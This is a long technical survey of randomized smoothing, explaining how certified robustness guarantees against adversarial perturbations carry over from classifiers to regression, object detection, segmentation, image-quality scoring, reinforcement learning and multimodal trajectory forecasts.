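# Randomized smoothing for regression, segmentation, object detection and reinforcement learning

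## What randomized smoothing guarantees, and what changes when the output is not a label

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that a small change to a machine learning model's input cannot change the answer much. It runs the model on many copies of the input, each with its own random noise, and combines the outputs into a single answer. Researchers first developed it for classifiers, which assign one label to an input such as a photograph. From 2020 on they extended it to models that return numbers, boxes around objects, a label for every pixel, images, text, or the actions of a game-playing program. The guarantee for a classifier is that the label stays the same, but for these other outputs researchers have to decide what to guarantee.

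### The attack and the smoothed model

Such proofs are needed because of adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a model fail. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe perturbations too faint to see on a display or hear through a loudspeaker that still change a classifier's label or move an object detector's boxes. Such perturbations rarely arise by chance, but they take little computation to find. Many defenses that withstood existing attacks later failed against better ones. A certificate is meant to end this cycle of attacks and defenses. It is a proved statement about the model's output that holds for every attack up to a given size, including attacks not yet invented.

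The attacker takes an input x, which is a list of numbers such as pixel values, and replaces it with x + δ. The L2 length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, may not exceed the attack size ε. Within that limit, the attacker may change the whole image slightly or a few pixels a lot. A length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). The attacker may also know the model's architecture and all its weights. In the threat model described in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), the attacker does not know the noise, because the defender draws it anew for every query.

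The defender makes noisy copies of the input x by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise level, to every coordinate. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the original network, called the base model, gives most often to these copies. A tiny perturbation δ can completely change the base model's answer at x, but the smoothed answer depends on the whole distribution of noisy copies around x. If x moves by a distance much smaller than σ, the old and new distributions largely overlap.

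### The basic inequality

How much the overlap is worth can be stated exactly. Take any yes-or-no event about the base model's output, for instance "the label is *cat*" or "the predicted temperature is below 20 degrees". Let p be its probability under Gaussian noise around the clean input. Then after any attack of size at most ε, its probability p′ satisfies

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) ≤ p′ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

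Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Every certificate for Gaussian smoothing in the following sections uses this inequality or a close variant.

The reason is geometric. For a fixed attack δ of length ε, the noisy copies of the clean input form a Gaussian cloud centered at x, and those of the attacked input form a cloud of the same shape centered at x + δ. The event corresponds to the region of input space where the base model's output makes the event true, and p is the share of the first cloud inside this region. The proof uses no other fact about the region, so it has to allow for the worst case, which is the region that holds the smallest share of the second cloud among all regions that hold a share p of the first.

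The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about optimal statistical tests, implies that the worst region consists of the points where the second cloud is thinnest relative to the first. The ratio of the second density to the first at a point z is exp((δ·(z − x) − ε²/2)/σ²), which varies only with how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack, δ. The worst region is therefore a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

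The problem is now one-dimensional. For the half-space to hold a share p of the first cloud, its boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x in the direction of the attack. (If p is below one half, the distance is negative and the boundary lies behind x.) The attack moves the center of the cloud by ε in that direction, so the remaining distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − ε. The share still inside the half-space is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ), which is the lower bound. The same argument applied to the opposite event, whose probability is 1 − p, gives the upper bound.

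Lecuyer and colleagues had proved a first guarantee of this kind with tools from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues a stronger one with tools from information theory, but both were loose. The guarantee of Cohen and colleagues is tight, meaning that p alone is not enough to prove a better bound, because a base model whose decision boundary is the worst-case plane meets the bound exactly. Salman and colleagues proved the same inequality in a different way in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). Their proof covers the average of any function with values between 0 and 1, so it applies to scores as well as to events.

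For a classifier, let the event be "the base model returns label A", with p above one half. After the attack, A still has the majority as long as Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) exceeds one half, that is, as long as ε is smaller than

σΦ⁻¹(p).

The certified radius, the largest attack size for which the certificate holds, is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower bound on the probability of label A under noise. Suppose 90% of the noisy copies receive label A, σ is 0.25, and the attack size ε is 0.2. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and ε/σ is 0.8, so after the attack at least Φ(0.48), or 0.685, of the noisy copies still receive label A. The radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. If the strongest rival label is known to have probability at most q, we can instead require the lower bound for A to stay above the upper bound for the rival. The radius is then (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is the same when q is 1 − p and larger when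 the remaining votes are split among several labels.

These formulas don't depend on the network's architecture or the number of input coordinates, so the method works on models far too large for other proof techniques. For a given p, the radius grows in proportion to the noise level, but more noise also makes the base model err more often, which lowers p. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base model on noisy images. The radius is measured in the L2 norm because the noise is Gaussian, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that other noise distributions suit other ways of measuring the attack.

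The inequality has two limits that matter later. First, a certificate guarantees that the answer is stable but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a model that is confidently wrong at x gets a certificate for its wrong answer. Second, the event must be fixed in advance, and its probability must be taken over all the noise. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) gives an example in which a system discards nine out of ten noisy inputs and one label wins nine tenths of the remaining votes. The inequality applies to the event "this input survives and receives this label", which may have a probability of only 0.09, so it would be a mistake to put p = 0.9 into the formula.

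### Estimating the probability

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, since that would require the network's output at every possible noise value. Cohen and colleagues instead estimate it from random samples. They use a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in most of their experiments, to guess the most frequent label, and then a separate batch of 100,000 to count how often that label appears. They need the second batch because the label chosen from the first tends to be overrepresented there. From the count they compute a Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact lower confidence limit for a proportion, and use it in place of p. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) changes the shape of the noise but still uses this procedure for its classifiers.

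The confidence level 1 − α accounts only for the randomness of these draws. With α = 0.001, the procedure has at most a one in a thousand chance of returning a label and a radius for which the guarantee is false. This bound applies to each input separately. It is not the probability that an attack succeeds, because if the certificate is valid, no attack within the radius changes the smoothed classifier's label.

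Estimating from a finite number of samples reduces the radius. In the example above, 900 votes out of 1,000 give a lower limit of about 0.87 and a radius of about 0.28, while 90,000 out of 100,000 give 0.897 and 0.316, close to the ideal 0.32. The number of samples also caps the radius, because even if all n samples agree, the lower limit is α^(1/n), which is less than 1. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 4σ at 99.9% confidence takes roughly 100,000 samples. Zargarbashi and colleagues use 2,000 runs of the network per image and consider even that too much computation for many deployed systems.

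A guarantee that combines several estimates has to divide its allowed failure probability, α, among them. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is already a problem for an ordinary classifier when the radius also uses the runner-up class's probability, because the safe correction divides α by the number of classes, which is 1,000 for the ImageNet dataset. The problem is much worse for an output with a million pixels.

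The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier defined by the exact probabilities, but a deployed system estimates those probabilities from a sample. An attack slightly inside the radius can lower the winning label's probability to just over one half. The sampled vote will then often be too close for the system to identify the winning label confidently, so it abstains instead of returning a wrong label.

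### Which event to certify

All this assumes that one output occurs in a majority of the noisy runs, but a free-form output almost never repeats exactly. A predicted distance of 14.203 meters becomes 14.198 under the next draw of noise. One could treat a whole segmentation map, which assigns a label to every pixel, as a single label, and the mathematics would still be sound. But *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) observes that a change at one pixel then counts as a different label. If 1,000 pixels each kept their usual label with probability 0.99, independently of one another, the complete map would recur in about 4 runs out of 100,000. Text has the same problem. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts the possible answers as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the maximum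 length, and concludes that smoothing over exact answers is essentially useless.

When the outputs are numbers, one can average the model's outputs on noisy inputs instead of taking a vote, as *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) does. Captions can't be averaged, however, and the average of two candidate boxes may not contain any object.

The inequality applies to any event, with or without labels or a majority, and the designer of the certificate chooses which one. A useful event is likely enough under noise to keep the lower bound high and specific enough to be worth guaranteeing. "The output is exactly this image" fails the first condition because its probability under noise is close to zero. "The output is some image" has probability 1, but it is too general to guarantee anything. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) remarks that for structured outputs it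 is not immediately obvious what the goal of robustness should be, and three answers have emerged.

The earliest approach is to certify every component of the output. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) treats an object detector as a function that returns a list of numbers, mostly the corner coordinates of its boxes. It bounds the probability that a coordinate falls below a threshold, which confines a chosen percentile of the noisy outputs, usually the median, to an interval. This is called percentile smoothing. For segmentation, Fischer and colleagues bound the probability that a pixel receives a given label, and let the model abstain at pixels where no label is frequent enough. In reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes, *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies that the action in each state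 stays the same. Users of these certificates learn exactly which parts of the output are safe. However, one unstable component prevents any guarantee about all of them, unless the model may abstain on it. The method also bounds each component as though the attacker could choose a separate perturbation for it, although the attacker must use the same perturbed input for all of them.

Other researchers certify the output as a whole. In center smoothing, Kumar and Goldstein assume a distance between outputs, such as one based on the overlap of two regions, and use the event that the output lies within a certain distance of a central one. This guarantees that an attack of size ε moves the smoothed output by no more than a stated distance. When the output is a set of labels, a natural measure is how many of them an attack leaves unchanged. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness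 Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) gives a lower bound on that number, called a collective certificate, which accounts for the attacker having to use one perturbed input against every prediction at once. An attacker who concentrates the perturbation in one corner of the image may have little left for the opposite corner. Neither guarantee identifies the parts that might change. A bound on distance is also only as useful as the distance function, since a small change in overlap could still remove a pedestrian from the output.

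The third answer is to certify a consequence of the output instead of the output itself. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) certify that the total reward of an episode exceeds a threshold, although individual actions may change under attack. They note that in the video game Pong, the agent's actions matter far more when the ball is approaching the paddle than when it is moving away. Wu and colleagues use two criteria, the stability of single actions and a lower bound on total reward. *TrajRS* (2026) reduces the forecast of a pedestrian's path to whether it stays within a safety distance of the true path. For generated text, Seferis and colleagues use a second model as a judge to classify each answer, for example as harmful or harmless, which makes the problem ordinary classification again. This approach is useful because these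 events can be very likely under noise even when no two outputs agree. But the guarantee covers only what the reward function, the safety distance or the judge captures. For example, two replies with no sentence in common satisfy the same certificate if the judge classifies both as harmless.

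## Bounding a single number: mean smoothing and percentile smoothing

Many outputs are lists of numbers that each have their own meaning, such as the horizontal position of a box's left edge, a person's estimated age, or the quality score of a photograph. Certifying each component separately gives every number its own interval, in its own units. An engineer who knows that the edge stays between pixels 493 and 507 under any attack of size ε can judge whether the remaining error matters. This approach also doesn't require defining a distance between outputs, and if an attack can move one number a long way, the intervals for the others are no weaker. Since each number is certified separately, it is enough to study a base model f that returns a single number.

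### The mean and its range

The obvious way to smooth such a model is to let g(x) be the average of f over the noisy copies of x. The basic inequality also holds for averages of functions with values between 0 and 1, so it covers g if f always stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u and we rescale it to (f − l)/(u − l). Chiang and colleagues write the result with an auxiliary quantity,

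η = σΦ⁻¹((g(x) − l)/(u − l)),

which changes by at most ε when the input moves by ε. In the original units, the average after the attack lies between

l + (u − l)Φ((η − ε)/σ) and l + (u − l)Φ((η + ε)/σ).

*Fortifying Time Series* (2026), which concerns certified anomaly detection, gives a bound of the same kind for outputs with a known range.

For a coordinate in an image 1,000 pixels wide, l is 0 and u is 1,000. Chiang and colleagues use a noise level σ of 0.25 and an attack size ε of 0.36 in their experiments, so ε/σ is 1.44. Since Φ(1.44) is 0.925, an average output of 500 (η = 0) gives a certified interval from 75 to 925, which excludes only the outer edges of the image.

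The interval would be just as wide if every noisy copy gave exactly 500, because the formula uses only the average and the range. A base model that returns 0 on one side of a plane through x and 1,000 on the other also averages 500 at x, and an attack of size 0.36 perpendicular to the plane, toward the 1,000 side, moves that average to 925. Any valid interval computed from only the average and the range must therefore include 925.

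Chiang and colleagues point out further weaknesses. The interval's width depends on where the average lies. An average of 500 gets an interval 850 pixels wide, while an average of 50 gets 1 to 419 and an average of 10 gets 0 to 188. An object in the middle of the image therefore has a weaker guarantee than one at the border, regardless of how the detector behaves on either. A few extreme outputs can also pull the average away from the rest. Finally, the output range must be known. Doubling its width around the same center, to be safe, doubles the width of the interval, and without any limits there is no certificate.

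### Percentiles instead of the mean

Chiang and colleagues replace the average with a percentile of the noisy outputs. The percentile at level p is the smallest value t for which the output is at most t with probability at least p, and the median is the percentile at level 0.5. Their certificate states that after any attack of size at most ε, the percentile at level p lies between two percentiles of the clean input's noisy outputs, those at the levels

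Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

To prove the upper bound, call the higher level p⁺ and let t be the clean percentile at that level. Since t depends on the clean input but not on the attack, the basic inequality applies to the event that the output is at most t. This event has probability at least p⁺ on the clean input, so after the attack its probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p⁺) − ε/σ), which equals p by the choice of p⁺. The percentile of the attacked outputs at level p therefore cannot exceed t.

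The lower bound works the same way. Let p⁻ be the lower level and s any value below the clean percentile at that level. On the clean input, the output is at most s with probability less than p⁻, so after the attack this probability is less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p⁻) + ε/σ), which equals p. The attacked percentile therefore lies above every such s, so it is no lower than the clean percentile at level p⁻.

Apart from the basic inequality, the proof uses only the ordering of numbers. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that other noise distributions have similar lower and upper bounds on probabilities, so the same argument gives percentile certificates for them too.

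Since Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, the two levels for the coordinate in the example are Φ(−1.44) = 0.075 and Φ(1.44) = 0.925. The attacked median therefore lies between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the clean outputs. The mean's bound used the same two numbers as fractions of the image width, whereas here they are percentiles of the model's outputs. If the noisy outputs follow a normal distribution around 500 with a standard deviation of 5, the interval is 500 ± 7.2. The mean's bound is that narrow only for attacks up to size 0.0045, which is 80 times smaller than the attack in the example.

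The table repeats the calculation for other ratios of attack size to noise level.

| ε/σ | Clean percentiles that bound the median | Median, for normal outputs around 500 with standard deviation 5 | Mean of 500, for a range of 0 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9th and 69.1st | 497.5 to 502.5 | 309 to 691 |
| 1 | 15.9th and 84.1st | 495 to 505 | 159 to 841 |
| 1.44 | 7.5th and 92.5th | 492.8 to 507.2 | 75 to 925 |
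| 2 | 2.3rd and 97.7th | 490 to 510 | 23 to 977 |

The median has an advantage only because the noisy outputs are close together. If the noise spread them evenly between 0 and 1,000, their 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles would be 75 and 925, the same interval as for the mean.

Outliers affect the median much less than the mean. In the example, slightly less than 7.5% of the outputs at each end could take any value, even infinity, and the interval would still lie within the range of the other outputs. Suppose 95% of the noisy copies give 200 and 5% give 800, because the detector sometimes detects a different object. The mean is 230, but the median and the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles are all 200, so no attack of size 0.36 can change the median. When there are only two possible outputs, the median is a majority vote and the certificate is the same as the one for classifiers.

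The certificate is tight for a linear base model. If f(x) = w·x, its noisy outputs are normal with standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the L2 length of w. The certified interval for the median is then ±ε‖w‖ at any noise level, and an attack of size ε in the direction of w moves the output by exactly this much. For a neural network, more noise brings the two percentile levels closer to the median but usually also spreads the outputs, so the interval can become narrower or wider.

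### From samples to confident bounds

To estimate the percentiles, Chiang and colleagues run the base model on n noisy copies of the input and sort the outputs in increasing order to get the order statistics K₁ ≤ K₂ ≤ … ≤ Kₙ. For the upper end of the interval, they need a value that is almost certainly no smaller than t, the true percentile at level p⁺. They use K_q, where q is slightly higher than the position p⁺ alone would give.

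K_q is too small only if at least q of the n outputs fall below t. Each output does so independently, with probability at most p⁺, so the count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. K_q is therefore large enough with probability at least

Σ C(n, i) (p⁺)ⁱ (1 − p⁺)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to q − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i outputs out of n. (The formula printed in the paper sums from 1 to q, which is off by one.) A binary search finds the smallest q for which the sum reaches the required confidence. A mirror-image calculation gives the position for the lower end. Both positions depend only on n, ε/σ and the confidence level, so one search serves every image and every coordinate.

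Chiang and colleagues use 2,000 noisy copies and a confidence of 99.999% for each bound. In the running example, the upper position would be 1,850 (92.5% of 2,000), but the search moves it to about 1,900. For normal outputs with standard deviation 5, this widens the interval from ±7.2 to about ±8.2. At this confidence level, the 2,000 ends of a thousand intervals all hold together with a probability of at least 98%. The bounds are valid for any output distribution and any sample size.

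As with classifiers, the number of samples limits the attack size that can be certified. If p⁺ is too close to 1, even the largest of the n outputs may lie below the true percentile, and the samples give no finite upper bound at the required confidence. *Stochastic BIQA* (Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) calculates that with 2,000 samples, ε/σ must stay below about 3.3 for the required position to exist in the sorted list of outputs. This calculation leaves out the confidence margin, which lowers the limit to about 2.5 at 99.999% confidence.

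The certificate bounds the exact median, but a deployed system returns the median of a sample. With 2,000 samples, the sample median lies between the exact 45th and 55th percentiles with a probability above 99.999%. Certifying a lower bound for the 45th percentile and an upper bound for the 55th therefore covers the returned value with the same probability. In the example, this widens the interval from ±7.2 for the exact median to ±7.8.

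### Tighter certificates for the mean

The mean still has advantages over the median. It is differentiable even where the base model jumps, and its gradient is the average product of each noisy output and the noise that produced it, divided by σ². The mean also changes only gradually as the input changes, whereas the median can jump. If half of the noisy outputs are 490 and half are 510, the mean is 500, but the slightest attack may move the median from one value to the other, so the median's certified interval is 490 to 510 even for a tiny ε.

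In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Jie Zhang and Natalie Frank tighten the mean's certificate with two more facts about the noisy outputs, their variance C and the length G of the mean's gradient. With the variance alone, the result follows from a short argument. Let r be the ratio of the attacked cloud's density to the clean cloud's density at a point. The attack shifts the mean by the average of (f − g)(r − 1) over the clean cloud. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this cannot exceed the standard deviation of f times the standard deviation of r. For Gaussian noise, the variance of r is exp(ε²/σ²) − 1, so the mean moves by at most

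√(C(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1)).

Zhang and Frank derive the same formula using the calculus of variations. Their derivation also shows that the worst base model is one whose output rises in proportion to r. The formula needs no range. In the running example, with C equal to 25, it gives 500 ± 13.2 instead of 75 to 925. The interval is wider than the median's ±7.2 because it has to hold for every distribution with a standard deviation of 5, not only the normal one.

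The gradient splits the output into a part that changes linearly with the input and a remainder. The linear part accounts for σ²G² of the variance, and an attack shifts its mean by at most εG. Only the remaining variance, C − σ²G², can contribute to a nonlinear shift. The bound becomes

√(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1 − ε²/σ²) + εG.

If the base model is linear, the first term vanishes and the example gives ±7.2, the same as the median. If the gradient is zero, it gives ±11.0. Between these two cases, the bound rises as high as ±13.2, so a larger gradient can make the certificate either looser or tighter. The algorithm therefore computes a confidence interval for G and uses the least favorable value in it. The estimates come from the same noisy outputs, so they require no further runs of the network. The bound depends only on the gradient's length, which takes far fewer samples to estimate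 than the full gradient of an image with thousands of pixels.

When the outputs also have a known range, Zhang and Frank combine all the constraints. This case has no closed formula, but they prove that the search for the worst base model reduces to a search over functions of one variable, which takes a computer about a second. If the variance is as large as the range permits, the variance constraint adds nothing, and the method without the gradient gives the standard bound.

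They tested the combined certificate on 100 images of rotated handwritten digits, with a network that predicts the rotation angle. The certified radius was the largest attack size for which the mean prediction provably changes by at most 10 degrees. With each method at its best noise level, the average radius was 0.090 without the gradient and 0.210 with it. α-smoothing, an earlier method based on trimmed means, reached 0.120. On 100 photographs of faces, with the estimated age allowed to change by up to 6 years, the averages were 1.651 without the gradient, 2.152 with it, and 0.817 for α-smoothing.

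The gradient multiplied the average radius by 2.3 on the digits but only by 1.3 on the faces, where the variance probably explains most of the improvement over the standard bound. The standard bound gives a radius of only about 0.11 for a predicted age of 30, a range of 0 to 116 years and the noise level of 0.75 that gave the best result. That noise level is very high for pixels with values between 0 and 1. Zhang and Frank report that the age error grows with the noise. A model that gives every face nearly the same age would also have a large radius, so the age radii need to be read together with the smoothed model's accuracy.

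The tighter certificate also has a weaker statistical basis. The confidence intervals for C and G rely on a normal approximation that becomes exact only as the number of samples grows, and the digit experiments use the estimated mean without a margin for error. In a check at 95% confidence, an attack inside the certified radius moved the prediction by more than 10 degrees for 2 of the 100 digits. One of these attacks needed only 39% of the certified radius. Two failures are within the 5% that the confidence level allows, but the order statistics behind percentile smoothing give a finite-sample guarantee without a normal approximation. The experiments don't include the median, so they don't show whether it would certify more than the tighter certificate on these tasks.

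### Certified image quality scores and other uses of the median

Percentile smoothing applies most directly to systems whose whole output is one number. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) calls it regression smoothing. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses it inside a smoothed classifier, where a second network sets the noise level for each image. Because an attacker could try to manipulate that noise level, the method takes the median of the second network's outputs under separate noise, which confines the level to a certified interval. The classifier's certificate can then account for that interval.

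The most detailed results come from image quality assessment. Video services and public benchmarks use neural networks to predict how good an image looks to people, often without an undamaged original for comparison. A developer of image-processing software could exploit such a network by adding a perturbation that raises the score without making the image look better. Shumitskaya and colleagues applied median smoothing to five of these quality models on three collections of photographs. They used 2,000 noisy copies per image and two settings: a weak attack of size 0.06 with noise level 0.12, and a strong attack of size 0.36 with noise level 0.18.

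Noise is a particular problem for this task because it is one of the defects a quality model is supposed to detect. Smoothing alone reduced the rank correlation between predicted scores and human ratings by 0.13 to 0.29 in the weak setting and by 0.25 to 0.43 in the strong one. Shumitskaya and colleagues therefore put a small denoising network in front of each quality model. The proof still holds because it treats the denoiser as part of the base model. They trained the denoiser to restore the pixels, preserve the model's original scores, and rank images as people do. This cut the loss of correlation to between 0.01 and 0.06 in the weak setting and between 0.02 and 0.09 in the strong one.

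With this denoiser, the certified intervals averaged 1.0% to 1.6% of the score range under the weak attack and 4.3% to 7.1% under the strong one, depending on the collection. These intervals are narrow enough to be useful for comparing photographs. If the intervals of two photographs don't overlap, no attack of the stated size on either or both can reverse their order. The standard bound for the mean would be far too wide for this, because for a score in the middle of the range it gives an interval covering 38% of the range under the weak attack and 95% under the strong one.

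A narrow interval is less useful, however, when the scores of different images lie close together. In the strong setting, smoothing without a denoiser gave intervals of 4.9% to 5.5%, compared with 6.8% to 8.3% for an ordinary denoiser, but it also makes the scores of different images more alike.

Shumitskaya and colleagues also attacked 100 images. At size 0.36, the attack raised the unprotected models' scores by an average of 5.0% of the range, while the smoothed scores rose by 0.14%, well within the average certified limits of −2.2% and +2.1%. This is weak evidence of the smoothed models' robustness, because the attack was optimized against the unprotected models. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could target the median directly, though the certified limits would still hold.

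The same group tried the smoothed score as a training signal. Image-processing programs that optimize an ordinary quality score can learn to produce artifacts that raise the score. When the group used one of the quality models to guide the denoising of 100 images, the remaining pixel error was 0.173 with the original model and 0.159 with the smoothed one. The smoothed model needed only 100 noisy copies per step.

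Certification makes assessing an image about 300 times slower. The denoiser also transfers poorly to new kinds of photographs. On a fourth collection, denoisers trained on just one of the other three lowered rank correlation by 0.07 to 0.13, while a denoiser trained on all three lowered it by 0.04. *FS-IQA* (2025) likewise uses the median to give a quality score with certified lower and upper bounds, and it accepts pairs of images as well as single ones.

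## Regression with an error tolerance, and forecasts with several likely outcomes

The certificates for the mean and the median start from an attack size and give an interval for the output. Often the user already knows which interval is acceptable. The operator of a delivery robot, for example, may accept an error of half a meter in its estimated position and want to know how large an attack must be to cause a larger error. The task is then to find the largest attack size for which the output stays within that tolerance.

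### A tolerance and a required success rate

*RS-Reg* (Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) lets the user choose a required success rate P and an accepted region for each output, such as all positions within 5 meters of a reference value. A model is robust up to attack size ε if, for every attack of at most that size, each output falls in its region with probability at least P. The probability is over the model's own noise, so the definition allows an occasional output outside its region.

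Let p be the probability that a single noisy run of the base model lands in the region on the clean input. By the basic inequality, an attack cannot push this probability below P as long as ε is at most

σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

With several outputs, the overall radius is the smallest of their individual radii. If P = 0.5, the formula becomes the classifier's radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), with "inside the region" as the label. A higher P shrinks the radius. If σ is 0.05 and 95% of the noisy runs land in the region, the radius is 0.082 for P = 0.5, 0.040 for P = 0.8, and zero for P = 0.95.

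This certificate covers a single noisy run. Averaging n runs ought to help, but the mean is sensitive to extreme outputs, so RS-Reg assumes known limits on the output. In the worst case, all accepted outputs are at the edge of the accepted region and all rejected ones are at the limit of the output range. A single rejected output then moves the average outside the region, so the user has to accept a wider region for the average than for single runs.

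In an experiment with DSAC*, a system that estimates a camera's position from a photograph, the tolerance was 5 meters for single runs and 15 meters for the average of several runs. The outputs were assumed to lie within a range 100 meters wide. For a position in the middle of that range, the average of ten runs is guaranteed to stay within its tolerance if two outputs are rejected, but not if three are. On 120 photographs of one scene in Cambridge, averaging reduced the position error, but the certified radii were smaller than those for single runs. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the wide output range.

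### What trimming adds

In the same year, Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues dropped the assumption of a known range in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*. Their smoothed model sorts the n noisy outputs, discards the k smallest and the k largest, and averages the rest. Here α is the share discarded at each end, k/n, not the α of the confidence level. The result is the mean when k = 0 and the median when k is close to n/2.

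The proof counts the outputs that miss the accepted region, which must be an interval. If at most k of them miss it, then at most k lie below it and at most k above it. Trimming removes all of these, so the average of the remaining outputs lies inside. If more than k miss it, the proof assumes the worst. When a single run lands in the region with probability q after the attack, the trimmed mean therefore does so with probability at least

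Σ C(n, i) (1 − q)ⁱ qⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k.

To get the certified radius, one finds the q for which this sum equals P and substitutes that q for P in the RS-Reg formula.

If each of 50 runs succeeds with probability 0.9, the guaranteed success rate without trimming is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, because all 50 runs have to land in the region. The guaranteed rate rises to 62% if the model discards 5 outputs at each end, 94% if it discards 8, and 99% if it discards 10. Trimming beats the 90% success rate of a single run only if the share discarded at each end is somewhat larger than the expected share of bad outputs.

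The effect on the radius is just as large. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.05, p = 0.95 and P = 0.8, a single run has a radius of 0.040. The plain mean of ten runs cannot be certified, because each run would have to succeed with probability 0.978, and the probability is only 0.95 even without an attack. Discarding the four lowest and four highest outputs before averaging lowers the required probability to 0.673 and raises the radius to 0.060.

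The guaranteed success rate rises with each further output discarded, so the median, which discards the most, always has the best certificate of this kind. However, lighter trimming gives a less variable estimate when the outputs are normally distributed and there are many runs. The sample median then has a variance 57% higher than the mean's, while a mean trimmed by 20% at each end has a variance only 14% higher. A trimmed mean also changes gradually in places where the median jumps.

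Percentile smoothing can certify a larger radius than α-smoothing for the same tolerance, because it counts the misses on each side separately. If 5% of the outputs lie above the region and 5% below, α-smoothing with very many samples certifies the median up to a radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28σ. Percentile smoothing certifies it up to σΦ⁻¹(0.95), or 1.64σ.

Miri Rekavandi and colleagues tested α-smoothing with DSAC* on 1,633 photographs from three Cambridge scenes, with tolerances of 1 or 5 meters. They averaged ten runs after trimming 35% of the outputs, or 3.5, from each end. If 3.5 rounds up to 4, only the middle two outputs remain, and their average is the ordinary median of ten. At every attack size tested, the smoothed positions had a lower certified median error than single runs, without widening the tolerance. This result is weaker than it looks because the lower bound on p had a confidence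 level of only 75%, and because the error measure added just 1.5 meters when an attack exceeded the certified radius, although nothing limits the error beyond that radius.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* objects that both methods center the accepted region on the base model's output, while a deployed system returns the smoothed output. A separate first batch of noisy runs could set the center at the smoothed output, because the basic inequality holds for any region fixed before p is estimated. Cohen and colleagues use a first batch in the same way to choose the label. Zhang and Frank argue that moving the center would invalidate the guarantee, which is true if the same runs set the center and estimate p.

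Zhang and Frank's own certificate is centered on the smoothed output from the start. Solving their variance bound for the attack size gives, for a tolerance τ and a variance C of the noisy outputs, a radius of

σ√(ln(1 + τ²/C)).

This is positive for any finite variance, whereas α-smoothing certifies nothing once p falls below the required level. In their tests, α-smoothing had a radius of zero for 59 of 100 faces, even at its best setting, and for all 100 digits at noise levels of 0.5 and above. It had the larger radius on 24 of the faces. The comparison is not quite like for like, because both methods used a "success probability" of 0.9 but the term means something different for each. For α-smoothing it is the share of answers that must be acceptable, and for Zhang and Frank's method it is the confidence in the estimates.

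α-smoothing may also work less well beyond simple problems. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) applied it to overfitted models. The method kept their error under attack stable on one-dimensional synthetic data but performed poorly on high-dimensional and real data.

### Forecasts with several likely outcomes

A tolerance around one reference value makes sense only if there is one value to be close to. Suppose a pedestrian walking toward a fountain will pass it on the left or the right. In 55% of the noisy forecasts, the pedestrian ends up 3 meters to the left of the fountain's center, and in 45%, 3 meters to the right. The mean is 0.3 meters left of the center, and trimming 20% of the forecasts at each end moves it to 0.5 meters. Both points are in the water, where none of the forecasts put the pedestrian. The median is one of the forecast outcomes, 3 meters to the left,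 but any attack larger than 0.13σ may move it 6 meters to the other side.

Averaging is still common. For example, *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) defines the smoothed forecast as a mean.

The tolerance approach could avoid this problem, because the accepted region can consist of two separate boxes. The forecast is very likely to lie in the left box or the right box, and neither contains the fountain. But the smoothing step is difficult, because the average of a point in the left box and a point in the right box lies in neither. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) therefore average only within each group of similar outputs.

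The method starts with a batch of noisy outputs from a base model that may itself be random. A standard clustering algorithm sorts these outputs into groups. The method then draws an axis-aligned box around a chosen share of each group, such as 85%, and the boxes must not overlap. Each point in the output space is assigned to its nearest box, which divides the whole space into one cell per box.

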